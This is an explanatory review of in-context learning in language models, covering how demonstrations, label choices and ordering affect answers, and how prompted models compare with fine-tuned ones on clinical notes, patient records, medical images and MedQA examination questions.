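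Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single attention layers on random regression problems, and the trained layers matched a step of gradient descent almost perfectly. However, they did not train the layers on text, and they left out softmax, the operation that standard attention uses to turn match scores into positive weights that add up to one. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

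Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the result does not apply to real language models. The hand-built version requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, but the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, are far less sparse. LLaMA-7B's predictions also changed when the team reordered the examples, whereas a gradient step on the average error is the same in any order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis. Although the regression result is good evidence that attention can learn a new rule from examples, it is weak evidence that a language model does so with a clinical prompt.

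### Random, flipped and invented labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and applying what the model learned in pre-training. Task learning is picking up a link between inputs and labels that the model did not learn in pre-training. In tests on three families of models, including GPT-3, task recognition alone gave useful accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas task learning improved with both.

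To test whether models depend on the link between each example's input and its label, Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones from the same set. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 datasets, though they ran the largest models on only six of the datasets. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, and performance mostly stayed well above the level without examples. If the models depended on the link between inputs and labels, random labels should have lowered performance much more.

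Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. When the demonstrations no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as poorly as with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which answers it can give and how to lay them out. There were exceptions to the average results, such as a set of financial news sentences on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

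*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), mainly from Google, reports experiments in which researchers swapped the two labels in every demonstration, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means that it mostly followed the swapped labels. Smaller models largely ignored them. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance.

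These findings can be reconciled. In the Bayesian calculation, random labels favour neither the normal meaning nor the swapped one, so a model's answer should follow its prior. Consistently swapped labels all favour the swapped meaning, and enough of them can outweigh a strong prior. The random-label experiment therefore shows that models can do without a correct mapping, but not that a consistent one would have no effect.

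The Google team also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy only a little in large models but much more in small ones. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion. Instruction tuning made PaLM models better at using invented labels but worse at following swapped ones. If a clinician redefines a familiar term in a prompt, an instruction-tuned model could likewise keep to the usual meaning.

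### Recognition and learning inside the network

Later work traced these abilities to particular attention heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that steer a model towards the set of permitted labels (recognition heads) and heads that steer it towards the correct label within that set (learning heads). They disabled the top 3% of each type in Llama3-8B and averaged the effects over seven datasets. Disabling the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30%, but the model still mostly chose a permitted label.

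Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, which suggests that induction heads usually make the permitted labels more probable, whether or not those labels are correct. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pre-training and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

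The most detailed account so far comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that sort short sentences into two classes, often with invented labels. The process works like a lookup table that the model builds inside the prompt:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads attend from each label back to the sentence before it, and store that sentence's class alongside the label.
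2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads match this class against the stored ones and copy the labels that go with it.

These counts are for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao tested the account by changing one thing at a time. When they kept a demonstration's label but replaced its sentence with one from the other class, the answer shifted a lot. A replacement from the same class barely shifted it. They found no step that resembles gradient descent.

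Their measurements also help explain why larger models are more likely to follow swapped labels. When the labels are real words, the answer depends partly on the demonstrations and partly on what the words mean. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the two influences were about equally strong, so they cancelled out when the labels were swapped. Both grew with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster. With swapped labels, the typical odds in favour of the demonstrated answer were about even at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.4 to 1 at 4 billion and 2.9 to 1 at 8 billion.

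Gao and Gao supported each step with interventions and controls, which makes their evidence much stronger than a correlation. They studied only a narrow kind of task, with at most twelve demonstrations and no instructions or long texts. The lookup also seems to require that the model can already tell the two classes apart, so it explains how a model attaches a new label to a familiar distinction but not how it would learn an unfamiliar one.

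### Order, choice and balance

Changes to a prompt that should not matter can have a large effect on the answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify new ones. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, depending only on the order of the four reviews. With two examples, reversing their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Results also varied with the choice of examples and the layout of the prompt. More examples and larger models did not reliably solve the problem.

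Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to three biases:

- **Majority label.** The model favours labels that are common in the prompt. This helps explain why one demonstration can be worse than none, since the model often just repeats its label.
- **Recency.** The model favours labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one final negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative".
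- **Common words.** The model favours answers that were frequent in pre-training. In a test with 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Gao and Gao found a group of about two dozen attention heads in Qwen3-4B that partly counteract the recency bias by making the most recently used label less probable. When they disabled the group, the model leaned towards that label.

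The order of examples was still a problem in later work. *Order Matters* (2025) cites several studies in which it mattered about as much as the choice of examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments in which changes to wording and format did not reliably stop order from affecting a model's answers, and researchers had to modify how the model represents position.

Developers can at least test for such effects. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) sets out three checks for tasks with graded answers, such as a five-point scale. One reverses the numbering of the scale, another reorders the 25 demonstrations, and the third moves the whole block of demonstrations relative to the case being graded. The correct answer keeps its meaning each time, so any change in the meaning of the model's answer is an error. The same checks would suit a clinical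 severity score.

### Correcting a label bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data. It keeps the prompt and its demonstrations but replaces the new case with a placeholder such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows for one label must come from the prompt or from pre-training. The correction divides the model's probability for each label in a real case by its probability for that label with the placeholder, then rescales the results to add up to one.

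Suppose that a model gives these probabilities for whether a patient has a fever:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Blank case | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real case | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real divided by blank | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The uncorrected answer is "yes". But the model gives "yes" an even higher probability when the prompt describes no patient. The real note therefore lowered the probability of "yes", so the corrected answer is "no".

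The team averaged the probabilities from three kinds of blank input. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and usually made results less dependent on the choice of examples. With four examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. In a few cases, the correction made no difference or made results slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues called the method contextual calibration, though it is meant to remove bias towards certain labels rather than to make stated confidence match accuracy.

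The correction also assumes that a blank case should give every label the same probability. That is reasonable for film reviews when half are positive. But if only one patient in a hundred has a disease, the model should lean somewhat towards "no", and the correction would remove that lean along with the bias. A hospital would then need to adjust the probabilities to reflect the disease's true frequency.

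### A disease absent from the training data

Moor and colleagues imagined a prompt with ten case histories of a new virus, Langya. Recognition and learning would give different results on this task. If in-context learning is mainly recognition, the model can recognise that the clinician wants a diagnosis and apply what it learned in training about other viral fevers, but it has no stored link between a pattern of findings and this virus. Transfer to the new disease should therefore be weak, and further case histories should add little. Min and colleagues warned that in-context learning may fail on tasks of this kind, and the proof by Xie and colleagues does not cover them.

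If the model can learn the link from the prompt, its estimates should improve as the clinician adds informative cases, and larger models should gain more. The experiments with swapped and invented labels support this only in part, because they mostly attach new labels to distinctions the model can already make. The Google team came closer to the case of a new disease by showing that large enough models can learn a linear classification rule from examples with meaningless labels. This gives some reason for optimism about a virus that combines familiar symptoms and laboratory results in a new way, but less if diagnosis depends on a sign that the training text hardly mentions. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites evidence that performance on rare patterns depends more on how often they occurred in pre-training than on how hard they are.

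Because all ten patients in the prompt have the disease, majority-label bias would also push the model towards diagnosing it in the next patient. Adding similar patients who turned out to have other conditions would reduce this bias and supply the missing contrast with the disease. The clinician's team could then shuffle the diagnoses among the case histories and compare the model's answers on new patients with those it gave using the true diagnoses. If the true diagnoses gave no better answers than the shuffled ones, the model would be relying on what it had learned in training.

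## Few-shot tests on clinical notes, patient records and medical images

Two research groups tested whether GPT-3 models could extract facts from medical text with few or no examples, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) advised biomedical researchers to fine-tune small models rather than prompt GPT-3 with examples. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) reported that the models did well on clinical notes without special training for medicine. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, tasks, scoring rules and baselines the groups used.

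### One hundred examples for every model

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues studied entity recognition and relation extraction. Entity recognition means marking every name of a certain type in a sentence, such as every disease. Relation extraction means deciding how two named things are connected, such as whether one drug changes the effect of another. Most of the text came from abstracts of biomedical papers.

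The team fine-tuned three BERT-style models, each hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, on 100 labelled examples per task. They took GPT-3's demonstrations from the same 100. A prompt could not hold them all, so the team used a search program to find the examples most similar to each test sentence, and included up to ten for entity tasks and five for relation tasks. They also chose the wording of the prompt using only those 100 examples, which made the test stricter than OpenAI's.

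The table gives F1 scores for GPT-3 and two of the small models. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and below.)

| Task | PubMedBERT | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 67.4 | 67.7 | 43.6 |
| Drug and chemical names | 87.3 | 84.6 | 73.0 |
| *Average of five entity datasets* | 68.2 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| Drug interactions | 31.8 | 38.4 | 16.1 |
| Links between genes and diseases | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
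| *Average of three relation datasets* | 39.9 | 47.4 | 36.0 |

GPT-3 beat PubMedBERT on links between genes and diseases, but the best small model outperformed GPT-3 on every dataset. When the team raised the number of labeled examples to 200 and then 500, the gap stayed about the same for disease names and widened for drug interactions.

GPT-3 did worst on sentences with nothing to extract. Up to half of the sentences in the disease dataset mention no disease. When the team removed these sentences, GPT-3's F1 rose from 43.6 to 59.8, while RoBERTa-large's rose only from 67.7 to 70.4.

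To find out why, the researchers took a prompt with two demonstrations and added a third whose correct answer was empty. The probability GPT-3 gave to an empty answer rose from 19% to 49% for sentences that mention no disease, as it should, but also from 16% to 41% for sentences that do mention one. GPT-3 seems to have learned that empty answers were common, but not that they depend on whether the sentence mentions a disease. This resembles the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues had found with film reviews.

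With drug interactions, GPT-3 made the opposite error and reported too many. Most pairs of drugs in the test had no interaction, but GPT-3 rarely answered "none", and fewer than 10% of the interactions it reported were correct. For example, one sentence lists several drugs that inhibit the same enzyme and adds that they should behave similarly, and GPT-3 reported an interaction between two of them. The 100 labelled examples contained equal numbers of each type of relation, so no model could learn from them how rare interactions were. Even with RoBERTa-large, only a quarter of the reported interactions were correct.

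In a check on 250 drug-interaction examples, the label-bias correction described earlier raised F1 from 23.6 to 26.1. Choosing similar demonstrations instead of random ones raised F1 more, from 18.6 to 26.1.

### Turning free text into structured output

Agrawal and colleagues used successors of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Four of their five tasks used snippets of clinical notes from hospitals in Minnesota, and the fifth used abstracts of clinical trials.

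Because a language model writes free text and a hospital database needs separate fields, the team passed each answer to a resolver, a short program that converts it into the required structure. For example, if a note says a patient has switched from Advil to Tylenol and the prompt asks for a list of medications, the model might write "Tylenol and Advil", which the resolver would turn into a list with two entries.

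One demonstration in the right format made the resolver much simpler, because the model copied the format. In a task of identifying what a pronoun in a note refers to, the resolver shrank from 50 lines of code to one, and the share of words in the answer that were correct rose from 58% to 77%. A demonstration with a wrong answer worked just as well (78%), which fits the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels often do little harm.

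The main results were strong:

- **Abbreviations.** "PT" in a note can mean physical therapy, prothrombin time or simply the patient. Without demonstrations, the model chose the right meaning 86% of the time, against 71% for an earlier method whose developers had trained it on millions of hospital notes.
- **Trial arms.** The model had to list the treatments that a trial compared. It got 17 of 20 abstracts right (85%), while PubMedBERT, fine-tuned on 4,800 abstracts, got 7 right (35%).
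- **Medications.** With one demonstration, the model found 90% of the medications in the notes, and 92% of those it listed were correct. A standard software package managed 73% and 67%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared GPT-3 with small models trained on 100 labelled examples of the task, whereas the baseline for abbreviations was an earlier method that used no labelled examples and was not hard to beat. Always choosing the most common meaning would have scored 79%, only 7 points below the GPT-3 model. The model's advantage is clearer on a version of F1 that gives rare meanings as much weight as common ones, where it scored 69, compared with 51 for the earlier method and 28 for always choosing the most common meaning.

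The scoring rule also affected the results on trial abstracts. When Agrawal and colleagues scored the model's extracted text word by word, it got 61 to PubMedBERT's 69. It scored higher than PubMedBERT when they checked whether it had listed the right treatments. The word-by-word score had penalised it for harmless differences, such as including a dosing schedule or giving an abbreviation without the full name. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also scored entities by strict matching, so some of GPT-3's errors there may have been equally harmless. A fine-tuned model can learn such labelling conventions from its 100 examples, whereas a short prompt conveys them poorly. However, the result on listing treatments rests on only 20 abstracts, which members of Agrawal's team judged by hand.

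The models also differed. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used the original GPT-3, whereas the other study used successors that OpenAI had trained on many kinds of instructions, up to about 2% of which were requests to extract information. Finally, the text differed, and gene names in research abstracts may be harder to extract than medications in a doctor's note. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues called the gap between the two studies' results surprising. Neither group tried the other's model on its own tasks, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

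Agrawal and colleagues found that if they asked for discontinued medications when a patient had stopped none, the model tended to list the active ones instead. This error matters because when a hospital searches its notes for a particular drug or disease, most of the notes won't mention it. The researchers avoided the error by asking for all medications and the status of each in a single prompt.

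### Extraction with newer models

Fine-tuning a large language model is less convenient than prompting it, but may keep the benefits of broad pre-training. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuned Llama models with fine-tuned BERT models on 1,588 notes from four sources. The models had to find medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, along with details such as dose and severity.

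Where training data were plentiful, the largest Llama 3 model was barely ahead at finding the main items, with an F1 of 93.2 against 92.1. On a source the team had kept out of training, it led by 87.2 to 79.8. This source was not completely separate from the training data, because some of its notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which had also supplied 25 of the training notes. The general model's advantage was therefore greatest where distribution shift was a problem.

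BERT was much faster, processing the 175 test notes in about five minutes on one graphics processor, while the largest Llama 3 model took more than two hours on two. A hospital with millions of old notes and a stable set of questions might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy for that speed. Agrawal and colleagues had already suggested a compromise, in which the large model labels the notes and a small model is trained on those labels. On abbreviations, the small model was more accurate than the large one, at 90% against 86%.

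Without fine-tuning, large models still made many mistakes. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes showed that the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 72.5. It found 76% of the conditions that were present, and 70% of its "yes" answers were correct. GPT-4o found fewer of the conditions (64%), but more of its "yes" answers were correct (79%). Some very small models gave nearly the same answer regardless of the note. One Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered "yes" to almost everything, while a later one of the same size almost never did.

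These scores probably understate what was possible when the paper appeared in November 2026, because the models were of the GPT-4o generation or older. Within the study, larger and newer models did better, mainly because they gave fewer false positives. The reference labels may also contain errors. Only one reader labelled each note, either a medical student or a first-year resident under a senior radiologist's supervision, and some conditions had to be inferred from medications or test results. Still, the best models made a substantial share of errors on a task that is much more ordinary in hospitals than picking out drug names.

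### Predicting outcomes from notes

Prediction requires a model to estimate something the note does not state, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, whereas in extraction the note contains the answer. To make this estimate, the model has to draw on what happened to similar patients or on general medical knowledge. Hospitals usually train prediction models on their own past patients.

Until recently, most evidence favoured such local models. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) concluded that language models without fine-tuning were improving with each release but were still less accurate and less robust than locally trained ones. *CliniBench*, a benchmark from 2026, tested how well models could predict a patient's discharge diagnoses from the admission note. Three BERT-type classifiers consistently beat 12 generative language models. Adding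 similar patients' cases to the prompt helped the language models, but the classifiers still did better overall.

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about predicting deaths. They gave models doctors' and nurses' notes from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay and asked for the probability that the patient would die before leaving. Without demonstrations, DeepSeek-R1 scored an AUC of 0.908 and GPT-5 scored 0.898. GatorTron, a BERT-type medical model that the team fine-tuned on thousands of patients, scored 0.880, although it had the advantage of being pre-trained on text that included notes from the same database.

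This is good evidence that a prompted model can match a specialized one on such a task, but weaker evidence that it is better. The test set had only 200 patients, most of whom survived, so a difference of two or three hundredths could easily be due to chance. Models like GatorTron also typically read only about 512 tokens at a time, much less than a day of hospital notes, so part of the gap may reflect how much text each model could use.

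Zhu and colleagues reported even higher scores for discharge summaries, with an AUC of 0.979 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but these scores don't measure forecasting, because a doctor writes the summary after the outcome is known. The team deleted words such as "deceased", but a summary can reveal a death in many other ways. They themselves describe the task as classifying documents.

The results for death and for discharge diagnoses do not necessarily conflict. The signs that a patient may die are much the same everywhere, and medical texts describe them at length. Discharge diagnoses have many possible labels and depend partly on how a hospital records them. A classifier can learn a hospital's recording practices from thousands of past patients, but a prompt has little room to convey them.

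### Predicting outcomes from tables of measurements

Much of a patient's record consists of numbers, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and here local models keep a clear advantage if they have enough data. In ClinicRealm, a network called AdaCare scored an AUC of 0.943 at identifying which patients had died in hospital, after training on 8,750 patients. With only ten training patients, it scored 0.800, still the best of the conventional models. GPT-4o scored 0.762 with a carefully formatted prompt and 0.860 when the team added in-context learning. (As with the discharge summaries, this was not an early warning, because the models had data from the entire stay.)

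*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) examined the case of very few patients more closely. Its three datasets covered death within 30 days from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. All three appeared after the two language models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the patients. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 50 patients with their outcomes, followed by a new patient. The conventional methods trained on the same patients. To reduce the effect of luck, Bigan and Dufour repeated each comparison with nine different training groups and tested every model on 400 other patients.

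With 10 patients in the prompt, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods achieved with 50. The language models were significantly better than every conventional method at 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and gastric cancer, and at 10 for leukaemia. Their results also depended much less on which patients were chosen as examples.

The most informative test in the study used a prompt without medical content. Codes such as "C0" and "C1" replaced the names of the measurements, the numbers were rescaled, and the outcomes were called 0 and 1. The statistical pattern was the same, but the language models now did no better than the conventional methods, so their earlier advantage had come from knowing what the measurements mean.

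The sepsis prompt printed in the paper has ten example patients, only one of whom died. One death cannot show which of 20 measurements matter, so the model must have relied mostly on what it had learned about sepsis in pre-training. This looks much more like recognising a task than learning one. The smallest prompt had ten patients, so the study doesn't show how well the models would have done with no examples.

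The results for two of the conventional methods, TabPFN and TabICL, support the same interpretation. Both are transformers that learn from examples in their input, but their developers pre-trained them on artificial tables with no medical meaning. They too performed worse than the language models when there were only ten patients.

Bigan and Dufour own shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models, and they call their results preliminary. They could measure accuracy because they had 400 more patients for each disease, but they acknowledge that a hospital with only 20 patients would have almost no way to check its model. The language models ranked patients well, but their raw probabilities were poorly calibrated.

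### Combining notes and measurements

Moor and colleagues expected a general clinical model to combine different types of data freely. Zhu and colleagues tried a simple form of this by putting a patient's measurements and discharge summary into the same prompt. GPT-5 identified deaths less well with both (AUC 0.920) than with the summary alone (0.976), even though it could have ignored the measurements. Its AUC with the measurements alone was 0.813.

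Layout made some difference, as a list of measurements worked best before the summary, while measurements written as sentences worked better after it. But the combination often still did worse than the summary alone. Networks that the team had trained specifically to combine the two sources didn't have this problem when identifying deaths. The best of them scored 0.956, slightly above the 0.943 for measurements alone but below the best result from summaries. The discharge summary is unusually informative, so extra data had little to add. Even so, the experiment shows that a model that accepts several types of data may not use them well together.

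Good predictions did not always come with good explanations. Five clinicians rated the reasoning of the best model for each task on a five-point scale. The best model for predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries had an AUC of 0.876, but its reasoning averaged only 2.8 for accuracy and safety.

### Images in the prompt

Moor and colleagues had found little evidence in 2023 that in-context learning worked beyond text. Shrestha, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Label-Efficient Cancer Image Classification in Oncology*, tested it with vision-language models, which process images and text together. They used three public collections of images:

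- tissue from bowel polyps, either harmless or potentially cancerous
- tissue from lymph nodes, with or without breast cancer
- skin lesions of seven types, including melanoma

Each prompt listed the possible diagnoses and asked for one of them. The team added 0, 3, 5 or 10 labelled images of each type, which it had chosen at random, and shuffled the order of the options so that a preference for the first or last would not distort the results. GPT-4o did best overall, with these F1 scores:

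| Images | No examples | 3 per type | 5 per type | 10 per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps | 60 | 66 | 72 | 81 |
| Lymph nodes | 59 | 64 | 71 | 79 |
| Skin lesions | 34 | 43 | 51 | 60 |

Demonstrations helped far more here than in many of the original GPT-3 tests, and scores were still rising at ten images per type. The demonstrations probably did more than clarify the form of the answer, since the prompt had already listed the options and described what to look for. Without examples, GPT-4o scored not far above chance on the two tissue tests, so it does not seem to have been able to link these images to the diagnoses reliably. This is some evidence that the model learned the task from the example images. A stronger test would shuffle the labels among those images, as suggested earlier for the Langya case histories.

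With ten examples of each type, GPT-4o still missed 42% of the melanomas, which is far from what a clinic would need. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that fully fine-tuned systems do better. Their experiment compared vision-language models only with one another, so it cannot show whether a small network trained on the same few images would have done as well. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had made that kind of comparison with GPT-3, and GPT-3 did worse.

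The test sets were also small, with about 160 images each, and contained equal numbers of every type. In practice, most skin lesions are harmless, so a model that does well on a balanced set may raise many false alarms. The images were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, although the low scores without examples suggest that this did not help much.

PaliGemma, a much smaller open model from Google, came close to GPT-4o on polyps, with an F1 of 79. The other two models, CLIP and ALIGN, also improved with examples, but unlike GPT-4o and PaliGemma they cannot take a sequence of images and labels as a prompt, so their results are less relevant to in-context learning as Moor and colleagues described it.

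### A new disease and a new scanner

None of these experiments directly tests the promises Moor and colleagues made about a new virus and a new X-ray scanner, though some provide clues.

Bigan and Dufour's results are a discouraging sign for few-shot learning on a new disease. Their language models needed few patients because they had already learned a great deal about sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. When Bigan and Dufour hid the medical meaning of the data, the models learned no more from ten or twenty patients than conventional methods did. A new virus would fall between these cases, since the model would have learned what the measurements mean but not which of them point to the infection.

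Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models could be useful for emerging diseases, and one of their datasets comes from the first COVID-19 outbreak. But by the time they ran their tests, the models' training text would have covered COVID-19 extensively. The outcome was also unusually easy to predict. A conventional model trained on only ten of these patients scored an AUC of 0.994. A fair test would need a model whose training ended before the disease appeared.

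Shrestha and colleagues showed that a few example images can improve a model's answers, which is necessary for a model to adapt to a new scanner from a few images. But their example and test images came from the same collection, so the model never had to adjust to a change of equipment. Researchers could test this by giving a model example images from the old scanner and then from the new one, and comparing its accuracy on new patients scanned with the new machine. If examples from the new scanner helped no more than those from the old, the model would be learning about the disease but not adapting to the scanner.

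## Medical examination questions and the shift from examples to reasoning

On clinical notes and hospital records, models trained on local data often match or beat a prompted general model. Examination questions suit general models better, because the right answers don't depend on how a particular hospital keeps its records. MedQA, a widely used set, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. One describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure, lists his three drugs and his vital signs, mentions a heart murmur and asks for the most likely cause. In the usual version each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

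Scores rose from about 50% to 96% in two years:

| Model and method | Demonstrations in the prompt | MedQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT (2022) | none | 50.3 |
| Flan-PaLM (2022) | 5 | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM with a majority vote | 5 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | none | 78.9 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt (2023) | 5, chosen for each question | 90.2 |
| o1-preview (2024) | none | 96.0 |

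Demonstrations explain only a small part of this rise. Most of it came from better models, written-out reasoning and majority votes.

### From Flan-PaLM to GPT-4

Flan-PaLM is Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model after instruction tuning. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, reported that it scored 67.6%, far above PubMedGPT, a much smaller model trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts. With few-shot prompting alone, using five demonstrations that the team had prepared with clinicians, Flan-PaLM scored 60.3%. It scored the same with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include intermediate steps and the model writes out its own steps before answering. The rise to 67.6% came from generating 11 reasoned answers to each question and taking the most common one. On a set of questions about research abstracts,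 the same method lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 75.2%.

Model size mattered more than any of this. With five demonstrations, Flan-PaLM scored 35.4% at 8 billion parameters, 46.1% at 62 billion and 60.3% at 540 billion.

Singhal and colleagues also adapted Flan-PaLM to questions that patients ask, calling the result Med-PaLM. Five clinicians helped prepare 40 example answers, which the team used to train a short string of numbers placed before every prompt, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. A panel of clinicians judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long answers agreed with scientific consensus, against 61.9% for Flan-PaLM and 92.9% for answers written by clinicians. The share of answers that could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.8%. Despite these large improvements in clinicians' ratings, Med-PaLM's preliminary score on MedQA was 67.2%, almost the same as Flan-PaLM's.

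GPT-4 raised the score without any special training in medicine. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), a team from Microsoft and OpenAI gave it the simplest possible prompts. With no demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 78.9%, 28 points more than GPT-3.5. With five demonstrations, the choice of which ones to use made little difference, as GPT-4 scored 81.4% with random ones and 82.3% with those Google's clinicians had selected.

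The team also tested GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. That version scored 84.5% with no demonstrations, more than the released model scored with five.

### How Medprompt works

Later in 2023, an overlapping team tried to find out how far better prompts could take GPT-4. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called their method Medprompt. Their main rival was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions and which scored 86.5%. Medprompt has four steps:

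1. **Write the reasoning.** GPT-4 works through a large set of practice questions and explains each answer. The program discards every question that GPT-4 gets wrong, because its reasoning there is probably faulty.
2. **Retrieve similar questions.** For each test question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions. It does this by converting every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists.
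3. **Build the prompt.** The five practice questions go into the prompt with GPT-4's explanations and answers, followed by the test question. GPT-4 then reasons its way to an answer in the same style.
4. **Shuffle and vote.** The program repeats the third step five times with the answer options in a different order, and takes the most common answer. This reduces the effect of any preference for, say, the first option.

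The team added the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. GPT-4's own reasoning added the most, 3.4 percentage points. Demonstrations added 2.2 points, as did shuffling with a vote. Retrieval probably added about one point, because GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own reasoning in five fixed demonstrations and no vote. That is 3.3 points below full Medprompt, and the vote accounts for 2.2 of those points. These figures are approximate because the gain from each part depends on which parts are already in place.

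The demonstrations seem to have helped largely by getting GPT-4 to reason at length. With the explanations that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, GPT-4 scored 83.8%, three points less than with its own. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps.

Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. On eight other sets of questions, including ones on law, accounting and nursing, it raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points over a prompt without demonstrations, compared with 7.1 on the medical sets. The team had set aside a fifth of the medical questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on these than on the rest, so they had not simply tuned the prompt to the test.

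Medprompt was good evidence that a general model could beat a specialised one on examination questions. But it was few-shot only in the sense that each prompt contained five examples. It retrieved them from a large pool of solved questions, and MedQA has more than 11,000 outside its test set. A hospital that wants a model to do a new task rarely has a similar pool.

### A model that did better without examples

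In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, without being asked to. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with no demonstrations.

They then tested the parts of Medprompt on the new model. Five demonstrations significantly lowered its MedQA score, averaged over three runs, and on the other examinations demonstrations either made little difference or lowered accuracy. Majority voting still raised accuracy on every set, and more detailed instructions helped slightly. When told to take its time, the model reasoned for longer and its accuracy improved meaningfully. Training had therefore replaced the most valuable part of Medprompt.

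Each four-point gain in accuracy raised the cost about tenfold. To answer all 1,273 questions, the team paid about $5 for 88% accuracy with GPT-4o and a few-shot prompt, about $50 for 92% with GPT-4o and Medprompt, and about $500 for 96% with o1-preview and a vote.

OpenAI did not publish enough about o1-preview to show how much of its lead came from reasoning. Other models allow a closer comparison. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists several models both with and without their reasoning mode:

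| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 75.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.5 | 93.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 91.4 | 91.2 |

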